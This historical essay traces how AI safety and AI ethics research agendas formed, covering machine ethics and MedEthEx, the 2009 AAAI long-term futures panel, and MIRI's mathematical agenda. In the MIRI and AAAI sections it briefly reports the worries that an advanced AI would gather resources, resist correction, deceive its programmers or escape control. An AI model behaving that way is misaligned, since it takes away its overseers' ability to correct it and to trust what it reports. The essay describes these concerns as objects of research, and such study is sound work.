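# How research agendas formed in the AI safety and AI ethics communities

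## What a research agenda is, and how to tell what shaped it

A research agenda is a document in which a group names the problems it thinks researchers should work on, usually with reasons. Between about 2004 and 2018, small groups of people worried about artificial intelligence (AI) wrote several. Few journals, departments or degree courses had established standards for what counted as a good question, so these groups were unusually free to choose their own. The AI safety and AI ethics communities both emerged during those years.

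AI safety is the community concerned with AI systems that do not do what people intend, and its members have historically worried most about future, highly capable systems. Their central term is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, trace the community's organised work to 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to build a safe advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. For the next decade the work was largely theoretical. Researchers imagined a machine as a rational agent maximising some quantity and asked what would go wrong. In Bostrom's best-known example, a system with the sole goal of making paperclips turns the whole planet into a paperclip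 factory. Burden and colleagues credit two things with drawing in people and money after that: Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the success, from 2012, of deep learning (training large neural networks on many examples), which gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like and something to experiment on.

AI ethics is the community concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems in use. Its members ask questions such as whether a program treats one racial group worse than another, or what people can do about an automated decision that went against them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology among its sources. AI ethics has no founding institute comparable to Yudkowsky's.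 Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe a longer tradition of research on algorithms and society that gained momentum once working systems began to cause visible, documented harm. They write that both communities took formal shape in the mid-2010s.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom write together. More than four in five co-authorship links in Roytburg and Miller's network stay within one community. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the vocabulary of 3,555 papers from the two communities. Only the ethics papers used words about racial disparity, injustice or facial recognition. Only the safety papers used words about catastrophic risk, or about backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model. Their selection of papers probably sharpens the contrast. For ethics, they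 took everything from two conferences that began in 2018, one on AI, ethics and society and one on fairness, accountability and transparency. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference to itself, so they extended an existing collection with work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, whom they found through earlier surveys of the field. One of those surveys was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is itself a research agenda, so an agenda can influence what counts as the field it proposed ten years later.

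### Where AI safety ends

People who work on AI safety disagree about what it includes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish three views. On the Safety Conception, AI safety is any project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so work on bias or privacy qualifies as fully as work on AI that escapes human control. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field consists only or mainly of work on catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception defines the field as projects that use the tools of safety engineering, such as listing the ways a system can fail and estimating how likely each one is. That definition would exclude much of the theory the community began with, including Bostrom's.

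Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the Safety Conception, but they collect evidence that the community often uses the catastrophic one. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, lists the risk that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation as the main reason it exists. The disagreement matters in practice because a field's boundary affects what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

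The boundary can also mislead a historian. Someone who holds the Safety Conception will see the absence of racial bias from an early safety agenda as an omission, but someone who holds the Catastrophic Conception will not. It is safer to use "AI safety" and "AI ethics" as names for two groups of people and to leave open what either group ought to study. Even the widest definition of AI safety would not merge the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves put questions about legitimate power outside AI safety, because those questions are not mainly about reducing harm.

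### What the documents can show

Most of the evidence about what these communities chose comes from four kinds of document. One is the agenda paper, a signed argument for working on certain problems. It gives a date, a list of problems and the reasons its authors were willing to publish. Readers can use the authors' names to look up what they had studied and who employed them. The paper does not show whether those reasons came before the choice of problem, because it would look the same if the authors had settled on a problem one of them knew how to attack and found the general argument for its importance afterwards.

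A workshop report is good evidence of who attended but weaker evidence of what they thought, because the organisers chose the guests and someone then had to turn a day or two of argument into a list of recommendations.

Problem lists are looser, and their compilers often want recruits. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a collection of open problems for mathematicians, urges readers to pick one "whose language already feels like home" and names funders. Such a list is much better evidence of what its compiler thought newcomers could start on than of which problems the compiler thinks matter most.

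A request for proposals, a funder's public call for grant applications on stated topics, is the firmest evidence of how money shaped an agenda. It has a date, often includes a sum, and comes before the work it funds. But funders commonly take advice from researchers before writing one. If a call matches what a group later publishes, the group may have chosen its topics to get the funding, or the funder may have taken the topics from the group.

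These documents reveal little about the problems that a group considered and dropped. Geneticists can measure that kind of loss because they upload their full results to public databases. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) looked at 148 studies of gene activity. The experiments had found 18,295 genes whose activity changed, and the titles and abstracts of the papers named 161. No abstract could name thousands of genes, but the 161 were ones that other people had already studied heavily. Little-studied genes had turned up in the experiments, and researchers left them out when they wrote the papers. AI researchers publish no comparable list of everything they considered for an agenda. Drafts, minutes, talks and later recollections recover some of it, though recollections have the same weakness as published reasons, since people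 compose them after the event.

### Money, training and tractability

Sociologists call the decision about what to work on "problem choice". Three explanations for a research group's choice recur in discussions of AI research: funders steered the group, its founders kept doing what their disciplines had taught them, or the group took up whatever was tractable, meaning problems it could make progress on with the methods and people available at the time.

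If funders drove a group's choice of topic, the topic should appear in a grant or a call for proposals before it appears in the group's own writing. Researchers should also change subject when the grants do, and work on the topic should decline when its funding stops. It is evidence against funder influence if a group listed its problems before any funder took an interest, or kept working on them when funding was scarce. A close match between funding and output is only weak evidence of funder influence, because it could arise either from grants producing papers or from papers attracting grants. For example, *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) found that spending on individual genes by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closely tracks the number of publications on them, with a rank correlation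 of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match.

If training drove the choice, the list should resemble its authors' earlier work, and people with the same worry but a different background should have drawn up a different list. Founders who had to learn a new field to work on their own agenda are evidence against this explanation. There are general reasons to expect training to have a strong influence. *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* treats problem choice as path-dependent, because each project builds on the expertise, reputation and contacts that a scientist gained from earlier ones. Scientists also have an incentive to stay in their field. In *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent*, a one-standard-deviation increase in a researcher's specialisation is associated with about 25 per cent more citations per paper, though the gain shrinks as careers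 lengthen.

There is less evidence from AI research itself. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and found that those in technical areas tended to value research on human subjects less than the others did. This makes it plausible that training affects which research people value. But the survey grouped people by their current area, after they had joined the field, so it does not show that training determined what anyone first chose to study.

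If tractability shaped an agenda, work on a topic should begin soon after the method, data or kind of system that makes it workable appears, and groups with different funders and backgrounds should converge on it. Researchers may even admit that they set aside a problem they thought more important because they could not make progress on it. Years of work on a problem with no method in sight would count against this explanation.

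How tractable a problem is depends on who is working on it and what resources they have. A logician can work on a question in mathematical logic that most sociologists could not, and a large enough grant can pay for the tool that makes a hard problem easy. Tractability is also hard to isolate in gene research. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* concludes that a gene's biology affects how easily people can study it, but warns that several of the measures involved are hard to separate from how much people have already studied the gene.

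### Do-able problems and undone science

The sociologist Joan Fujimura combined these explanations in her 1987 work on "do-able" problems. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) applied the idea to a whole branch of medicine. A problem is do-able when scientists can investigate it with existing techniques, when their laboratory has or can easily get the staff and equipment, and when the result will satisfy an audience that matters, such as a funder. All three conditions must hold, so a problem can be important or well funded and still not be do-able.

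Her example was the oncogene, a normal gene that has changed into a cause of cancer. Until the mid-1970s, biologists could not test theories of cancer at the molecular level. In 1973 they joined the DNA of a simple organism to that of a complex one. By 1977 they could clone genes and read their sequences quickly, and by 1982 a laboratory manual gave step-by-step instructions for the techniques. Supporters of the oncogene theory then published review articles, similar to agenda papers, proposing questions that other laboratories could take up with the skills and equipment they already had. They also mailed out the genetic probes needed to begin. The NIH had no funding category for oncogenes before 1983. It listed 54 projects and $5.5 million in funding that year, and 648 projects and $103.2 million in 1987.

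The dates suggest that the techniques came first and that much of the money followed, though the grants alone might give the impression that the NIH had created the subject. However, the National Cancer Institute had been moving its basic-research funds towards molecular biology since 1978. Researchers who studied tumour viruses also had a motive to switch, because critics complained that their work had done little for human cancer. By 1984, in Fujimura's judgement, scientists were joining mainly because so many others had. Researchers' reasons for staying with a problem can be quite different from their reasons for starting on it.

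In *Undone Science* (2010), Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues use the term for research that social movements or other civil society groups consider worthwhile but that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored. One of them, David Hess, argues that research tends to follow the interests of privileged groups because elites set the priorities of public and private funders. Complaints from outsiders are useful for studying agendas because they are one of the few records of missing problems. Such a complaint establishes that a topic is absent, but it takes further evidence to show that somebody's interests kept it off the agenda, ideally a sign that the people who wrote the agenda considered the topic and dropped it for that reason.

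Topics go missing for other reasons too. Some research is impractical. Campaigners against chlorine chemistry argued that no government could test tens of thousands of chlorinated substances one at a time, so calls for more testing only propped up an unworkable system. Scientists also censor themselves. Joanna Kempner and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities. One avoided primate experiments for fear of animal rights activists, and others thought it too risky to run trials that would teach alcoholics to drink in moderation. Kempner chose interviewees to show the range of such experiences, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common they are, but they do show that a field's agenda can change even when its funding doesn't.

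### Four questions to ask of an agenda

The same four questions apply to an agenda from either community. The first is what reasons its authors gave. Those reasons should be considered as they stand, each with its date, because an explanation from the year of the choice is worth more than one from a decade later. The second is what the grants and authorship show: who paid and when, what the signatories had worked on before, and whether any of them also advised the funder. The third is what critics allege without direct evidence. An allegation may well be true, and a pattern of funding can make it more likely, but it should be kept separate from what the documents establish. The fourth is what became of the list.

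The answers will be fuller for some agendas than for others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding and disciplinary make-up among the open questions about both communities. They add that scholars have begun to map AI safety as a social world, but that there is little comparable work on AI ethics. If there is little evidence about what shaped an ethics agenda, that doesn't mean money or training mattered less.

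It is easier to count what happened to a list of research problems than to interpret it. People may keep working on the problems, cite the list but work on something else, or keep its headings for quite different research. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations, a mathematical programme on how an ideal reasoning agent should model the world and make decisions, fell from 17.6 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025. A share can fall that far because the work stopped or because the rest of the field grew. A topic's survival is also hard to interpret. Stoeger and colleagues found that the 16 per cent of genes that researchers had published on by 1991 still accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. Some of those genes merited close study, but topics also attract attention because they started early, so a topic's long life is weak evidence that its founders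 chose well.

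## Machine ethics and the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, 2004 to 2009

Before AI safety and AI ethics became separate communities, two groups tried to say what researchers should do about machines that act with less and less human supervision. One group, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, called its subject machine ethics and wanted to build moral reasoning into machines. The other was a panel of well-known AI researchers, convened in 2008 by the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), their scientific society. Many of the problems they listed are familiar today, but neither list became the research programme of a large community.

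### The symposium of 2005

The writer Mitchell Waldrop called for a "theory and practice of machine ethics" in 1987, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Organised work came later. From 2002, a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, hosted workshops on decision-making in humans and AI. *A Brief History of Machine Ethics and Related Work* lists Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Nick Bostrom among the participants.

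Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and his wife, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, distinguished machine ethics from computer ethics. Computer ethics dealt with what people do with computers, such as hacking or copying software, while machine ethics dealt with how machines behave towards people.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the Andersons' early work with a grant of $110,631 for 2005 and 2006, according to its public award record, *SGER: Towards Machine Ethics*. The Andersons and a colleague, Chris Armen, promised two prototypes, one of which would learn how to weigh competing duties, as well as a position paper, a website and an AAAI symposium. The grant therefore came before the symposium, but the applicants seem to have chosen the topic. The NSF filed the award under information systems in general,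 and nothing in the record suggests that it had asked for work on machine ethics.

The symposium took place in Arlington, Virginia, in the autumn of 2005. AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers, on subjects ranging from Asimov's laws of robotics to the legal status of machines. The organisers turned down a paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin but invited him to present a poster. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that people can design the motives of intelligent machines and need a political movement to regulate them.

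In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that all but one of the papers on implementation relied on logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. He also found no serious discussion of what would happen to society if machines could do every job. Hibbard had a grievance, and he separated logic from learning too sharply, since the Andersons' own program learned its logical rules from examples. But he shared their general worry, had different ideas about intelligence, and proposed a different problem, which is some evidence that researchers' training shaped the agenda.

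### How MedEthEx weighed duties

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes JEREMY, a program that preceded the Andersons' work on medicine and turned Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism into arithmetic. For each possible action, the user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring each person, from +2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person, added up the results and recommended the action with the highest total. The team moved on because most ethicists think utilitarianism gives the wrong answer in some cases, such as when it justifies killing one person to save five.

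They preferred a theory that the philosopher W. D. Ross published in 1930. Ross listed seven duties, among them keeping promises and avoiding harm. He called them prima facie duties because a stronger duty can override any of them. But he offered only intuition for deciding which of two conflicting duties is stronger, and a programmer cannot write intuition down. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson report that the chance of finding the missing rule with a computer was a major reason the philosopher on the team took up machine ethics.

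The team then chose medical ethics, and published five reasons at the time. A standard textbook on the subject used four duties instead of Ross's seven. One of the team had a background in biomedical ethics. Health workers would usually have the information the program needed. Medical ethicists agreed with one another more than ethicists in other areas did. There was also a pressing need for advice. The first four reasons concern training and tractability, and only the last concerns the importance of the problem.

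The resulting program, MedEthEx, dealt with a single dilemma in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The doctor has three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

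A user first scores both actions on each duty. The scores for harm and benefit run from −2 to +2. On autonomy, trying again scores −1, accepting a refusal that is not fully autonomous scores +1, and accepting a fully autonomous one scores +2. The program then subtracts one action's scores from the other's. The team trained it on the four cases below, where each number is the score for accepting the refusal minus the score for trying again.

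| What the patient refuses, and why | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | −4 | −4 | +3 | Accept |
| A medicine that could only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | 0 | −2 | +2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | −2 | −2 | +2 | Try again |
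| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0 | −4 | +2 | Try again |

The program used inductive logic programming to search for a rule that covered every right answer and no wrong one. Its examples were these four cases and, as wrong answers, the same four with the actions swapped. The resulting rule has four conditions, any one of which makes an action preferable. One is that the action leads by at least 3 on autonomy, whatever the other scores. Under this condition, the doctor should respect the religious patient's decision, although he will probably die. Another is that the action leads by at least 1 on avoiding harm and trails by no more than 2 on autonomy. In the chemotherapy case, trying again leads by 2 on avoiding harm and trails by 2 on autonomy, so the doctor should try again.

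Under the rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. The scoring scheme allows 18 cases, and the rule learned from four of them gave the right answer in the other 14. The Andersons believed that ethicists had followed this rule without anyone stating it.

It was a modest test. The answers counted as correct came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist. The user still had to make the hardest judgement, whether a refusal was fully autonomous, although the design included questions to help. MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype, but the Andersons reused its rule to decide when to remind patients to take their medicine and when to alert a carer. By 2010 they had put a principle of this kind into Nao, a toddler-sized robot, according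 to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* (2010).

### Wallach and Allen's map of the field

Wendell Wallach of Yale, the philosopher Colin Allen of Indiana University and the consultant Iva Smit set out a broader programme in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). They began with the driverless trains already running in several cities. If one were out of control, with five workers on one track and a child on the other, should its software take that into account? They proposed that engineers and philosophers work together on "artificial moral agents", programs that behave as if they were moral, and leave aside whether a machine could be moral in the full sense.

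Their list consisted mostly of questions about whose values such a program should follow, whether anyone can turn Kant's or Bentham's theory into a workable algorithm, who is responsible when the program does harm, and whether the whole project should wait until that is settled. Wallach and Allen developed the programme at book length in *Moral Machines* (2009). According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they divided existing work into top-down approaches, which program an ethical theory directly, bottom-up approaches, which rely on learning or artificial evolution, and hybrids of the two. It is less clear who funded this work than who funded MedEthEx.

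Allen and colleagues also wrote that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people, and that the benefits of autonomous machines would most likely outweigh the drawbacks. They were interested in small advances on existing technology.

### The AAAI panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel as AAAI's president and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. He told The New York Times for *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that technologists and others were talking more and more about the rise of intelligent machines, and that he thought AI researchers would eventually have to make some kind of statement. The panel was therefore partly a response to public alarm about a subject that most of its members did not work on.

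AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the chairs. They talked by email and telephone for several months and met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. AAAI commissioned the study, and neither its page on the panel nor the interim report names an outside funder. Wallach and Allen (2009) remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the machine ethics community had attended.

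The interim report by the panel's chairs, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes three subgroups: one on the pace of progress and loss of control, one on shorter-term challenges, and one on ethical and legal issues. The first considered the "intelligence explosion", an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. If a machine can design a machine more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same, intelligence might quickly rise far beyond the human level. The panel was sceptical overall about this and about any large-scale loss of control. The chairs did not publish the arguments behind the scepticism or a probability estimate, but they recorded a suggestion that researchers explain to the public why such outcomes were unlikely.

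Even so, the panellists agreed that research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted technical work to define an intelligence explosion more precisely and estimate how likely one was.

The panel's shorter-term recommendations were more specific. Its members wanted AI methods that protect privacy, smoother handovers between automatic and human control, and machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. They also foresaw malicious software that would study its victims for a long time before acting, and urged work on defences even though they knew of no such attack. The legal subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system made a costly mistake, and how people would be affected by machines that appear to care about them but feel nothing. It wanted ethicists,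 psychologists and legal scholars to join the research.

The New York Times expected a report from the meeting later that year. The only report on AAAI's page is the chairs' interim report, which Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

Horvitz (2014), in *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that he thought the panel had raised too many questions for a single meeting, and so proposed a century-long study to Stanford University. The study began in December 2014. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, describe its first report, published in September 2016, which examined eight areas of city life, including transport, healthcare and policing, and concentrated on specialised systems instead of general intelligence. Grosz and Stone had both been members of the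 2009 panel. The project later added the AI Index, which publishes yearly figures on the field.

### Why neither list drew a large community

A shortage of money is part of the explanation. The NSF reports giving the University of Hartford a second grant of $76,243 for this line of work in 2011. The two grants total about $187,000 over a decade, enough to support a small team but not a field. The AAAI panel recommended "investment" in several subjects but issued no call for proposals. The Singularity Institute, by contrast, belonged to a small network with committed private donors; Timelines Wiki names Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as its key early funders. Larger sums for AI safety research followed a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico.

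But machine ethics did eventually get funding. *Machine ethics*, an archived Wikipedia article, reports that in 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for university research on the ethics of autonomous robots. The field survived but seems to have stayed small, which suggests that funding was not the only obstacle. PlanetKR's *AAAI Machine Ethics Workshop First CFP* invited papers for a one-day workshop in January 2026.

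The lack of deployed systems probably mattered more. Allen and colleagues could point to robot vacuum cleaners, hospital couriers and Sony's robot dog, none of which faced hard moral choices. The Andersons had to construct their cases from the literature on medical ethics. No artificial moral agent was in use, so nobody could collect a few thousand of its decisions and check them for errors.

Other automated decisions were already affecting people, though. Allen described how, after he had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific, a credit card company's computer blocked his card because a purchase looked suspicious. He did not think this was morally serious in itself, but used it to ask how people would feel if a medical system refused a life-saving operation. AI ethics researchers later built much of their field on studying which groups of people such ordinary automated decisions harm. Machine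 ethicists had less to study, partly because of the technology and partly because they wanted to give machines a moral faculty and so had less reason to audit machines that lacked one.

Lack of a venue is the weakest explanation. Besides the Baden-Baden workshops and the 2005 symposium, machine ethicists had a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006 and a Cambridge University Press collection in 2011. The AAAI panel had the backing of the field's oldest major scientific society and presented its work at a large international conference in July 2009. Machine ethics might have benefited from its own annual conference, as the researchers who began meeting at the fairness workshops later did. But AI safety grew without a dedicated peer-reviewed conference, so the lack of one cannot have been decisive.

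Fujimura's idea of a do-able problem suggests a further difficulty. MedEthEx suited its makers' skills and small budget, but no hospital or company was waiting for the result. The AAAI panel had an audience, the worried public, and proposed to tell it that the most dramatic danger was unlikely. The panellists already had their own established research subjects, so they could sign the recommendations without changing what they worked on. The interim report made none of them responsible for carrying the recommendations out.

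### The same questions under other names

Several of these questions came up again in later AI safety and AI ethics research. In 2009 *The Conscience Of The Machine*, in Philosophy Now, introduced machine morality and described the field's main task as making autonomous systems safe and ensuring that their actions reflect human values, which is close to what researchers now call alignment. Hibbard's proposal to design a machine's motives is even closer to alignment. The panel asked for privacy, explanation and clear liability, which became central concerns of AI ethics. It also called for ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is now part of AI safety.

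The evidence of direct influence is uneven, but it is good for the panel. In his 2014 memo, Horvitz explicitly carried over two of the panel's topics, criminal uses of AI and liability. He also linked the panel's review of modern versions of Asimov's laws to research on safe autonomous behaviour, and asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. Grosz and Stone add that the resulting Stanford report helped shape a series of White House workshops.

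The evidence is thinner for machine ethics. Bostrom had taken part in the Baden-Baden workshops, and *Machine ethics*, a page on LessWrong, a website popular with AI safety researchers, quotes Wallach and Allen. However, Burden and colleagues concentrate on Yudkowsky and Bostrom in their history of AI safety in the 2000s. The technical problem had also changed. The Andersons asked what rule a machine should follow, and because they wrote the rule in explicit logic, they could inspect it and know that the program would apply it. Alignment researchers also have to ask whether a system trained on examples or rewards has learned the intended rule.

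Researchers in medical ethics later returned to the Andersons' question. In *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making* (2023), Meier and Hein presented a program that advises on a range of hospital dilemmas instead of one. In *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), Horvitz and Stone published a new list of ten priorities with Vincent Conitzer and Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel. They noted a growing divide between researchers concerned with AI's short-term effects and those concerned with its long-term effects, and argued that both kinds of effect, which one short report had covered together in 2009, were critically important.

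## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical agenda, 2013 to 2024

From 2006 to 2012, the staff of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute worked mostly on winning supporters. They ran the yearly Singularity Summit conference, taught courses on clear thinking, and published essays on LessWrong. In December 2012 they sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to change the institute's name to avoid confusion between the two. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It now wanted to recruit mathematicians, and MIRI (2013) explained that it had chosen a general name because researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere that sounded narrow or partisan.

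### From outreach to mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director from 2011 to 2015 (Timelines Wiki, *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*), announced the change in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*. A fuller statement followed in April 2013, after three months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. The goal was "Friendly AI", the institute's name for an AI that keeps humane values while it improves itself.

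In that statement, MIRI (2013) compared mathematics with strategic research and philosophy. Strategic research tries to forecast how AI will develop and what people could do about it, and the philosophy included the question of how to work out what humans value. Few people could do either well, so even with money it was not easy to hire more of them. In mathematics, the institute had Yudkowsky, who had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI. Mathematicians could also understand a clearly stated problem quickly, and might enjoy working on it without sharing the institute's worries. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one draft result within hours of it appearing online.

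These reasons mostly concern what a small institute could get done and whom it could attract. But Muehlhauser also wrote, in the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), that he considered the mathematics the most valuable work the institute could do.

The institute had first run a trial in November 2012, when four people spent a week on one problem, mainly to learn how tractable it was and how large a team should be. They were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google (MIRI 2013). They began from the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The group found a partial way around this limit using probabilities, in which a system can be right about its own degrees of confidence to any precision short of exactness.

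Twelve people attended a larger workshop in April 2013, for up to three weeks. They tried as many problems as they could, to find out which were most tractable and who was good at them. The three problems they made the most progress on were all in mathematical logic. According to the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, 35 researchers attended that year's five workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science.

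The institute had already decided on mathematics when it sent out the invitations, so those figures cannot show that training drove the choice. The earlier history is better evidence. Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, worked on early versions of many of the problems between 2003 and 2009, before the institute adopted its mathematical strategy. He did some of this work with Herreshoff, who later took a mathematics degree at Stanford.

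Funding made the change possible but does not seem to have determined the subject of the research. Most of the proceeds from the conference went into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers, according to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). From March 2013 to February 2014 the institute received about $1.66 million. Jed McCaleb, a developer of digital currencies, gave $525,000 in a digital currency, the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype, gave $100,000. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000. The institute received no grants in that period, and only began applying for them in late 2013, after it had chosen its direction.

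About 35 of the larger donors told MIRI why they had given. Roughly half mentioned the new technical research, but they answered after the change, so this is evidence that they approved of it, not that they had asked for it. Twenty-one had first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues more generally that close ties between funders and researchers can let a few ideas dominate the field. The donors' answers fit that description, though they do not show that anyone passed over a better idea.

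### Three challenges and six topics

In December 2014 the institute published its research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Fallenstein had been a mathematics student in Vienna, and Soares had worked through textbooks from the institute's reading list in order to attend a workshop in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) feared that most goals would give a smarter-than-human system a reason to gather resources and resist correction, since both would help it succeed. From this they derived three challenges, which they divided into six topics.

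| Challenge | Topic | Central question |
|---|---|---|
| Build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has | Realistic world-models | How should an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself? |
| Build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has | Decision theory | Which of the available actions is best? |
| Build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has | Logical uncertainty | How confident should a reasoner be of a conclusion it has not had time to work out? |
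| Build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has | Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself? |
| Make sure the agent helps its programmers to correct it | Error-tolerant design | How can programmers build an agent with no incentive to deceive them? |
| Specify beneficial goals | Value learning | How can a system learn what people want? |

Four of the six topics address the first challenge. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that this challenge raised the largest number of questions that were tractable at the time, but they did not call it the most important.

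### Logical uncertainty

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about what follows from information a person already has but has not fully worked through. For example, a ball dropped into a box might pass through an elaborate contraption of levers and ramps and come out of one of two chutes. Someone who does not know what is inside can use ordinary probability to say how likely each chute is. Someone who has a complete plan of the contraption but has not had time to trace the ball's path is logically uncertain, because the plan determines which chute the ball will take.

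Standard probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about what follows logically from known facts. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If a reasoner is certain of a machine's plan, and the plan implies that a ball leaves by the left chute, then the reasoner must give the left chute probability 1, however long the proof is. A reasoner who obeys this rule must already know every consequence of its beliefs. No real reasoner does, and an AI would face the same difficulty whenever it predicted the effect of a plan or program.

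One approach is to spread probability over every combination of answers that has not yet led to a contradiction. Take two statements about the box, "the ball leaves by the left chute" and "the last lever tips". A reasoner with no other information might give each of the four combinations of true and false a probability of 1/4, which gives the left chute a probability of 1/2. Suppose the reasoner then works out that if the last lever tips, the ball must go left. This rules out one combination, the other three rise to 1/3 each, and the left chute rises to 2/3. If the reasoner then proves that the lever does tip, only one combination remains, and the probability of the left chute becomes 1.

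The example does not show how to choose the starting probabilities, which is the hard part. Equal shares work for four combinations, but arithmetic has infinitely many sentences. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a program can list leaves some of those sentences neither provable nor refutable. A reasoner needs sensible starting probabilities for all the sentences, and must be able to calculate them at least approximately. In 2013 Marcus Hutter and his colleagues defined a set of probabilities with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed the same year that no program could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein said it was not yet clear which properties were desirable, or which were possible together.

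### Playing against a copy

The decision theory topic starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this example, the agent's winnings are as follows, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $2 | $0 |
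| Agent defects | $3 | $1 |

The usual argument for defecting holds the other player's choice fixed. Defecting pays $3 instead of $2 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects, so it is better by a dollar either way.

If the other player is instead an exact copy of the agent, a program with the same code and the same information, both will make the same choice even though neither can affect the other. The only possible outcomes are $2 each or $1 each, so the agent does better by cooperating. The usual argument for defecting fails because it compares outcomes in which the two programs choose differently, and those cannot happen.

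To avoid the mistake, an agent has to ask what would happen if it chose differently. For a program that always gives the same output, this means imagining that a fixed calculation has a different result, like asking what else would be true if 7 times 8 were 54. Soares and Fallenstein call this a logical counterfactual. They knew of no satisfactory theory of which other facts should change along with the imagined result.

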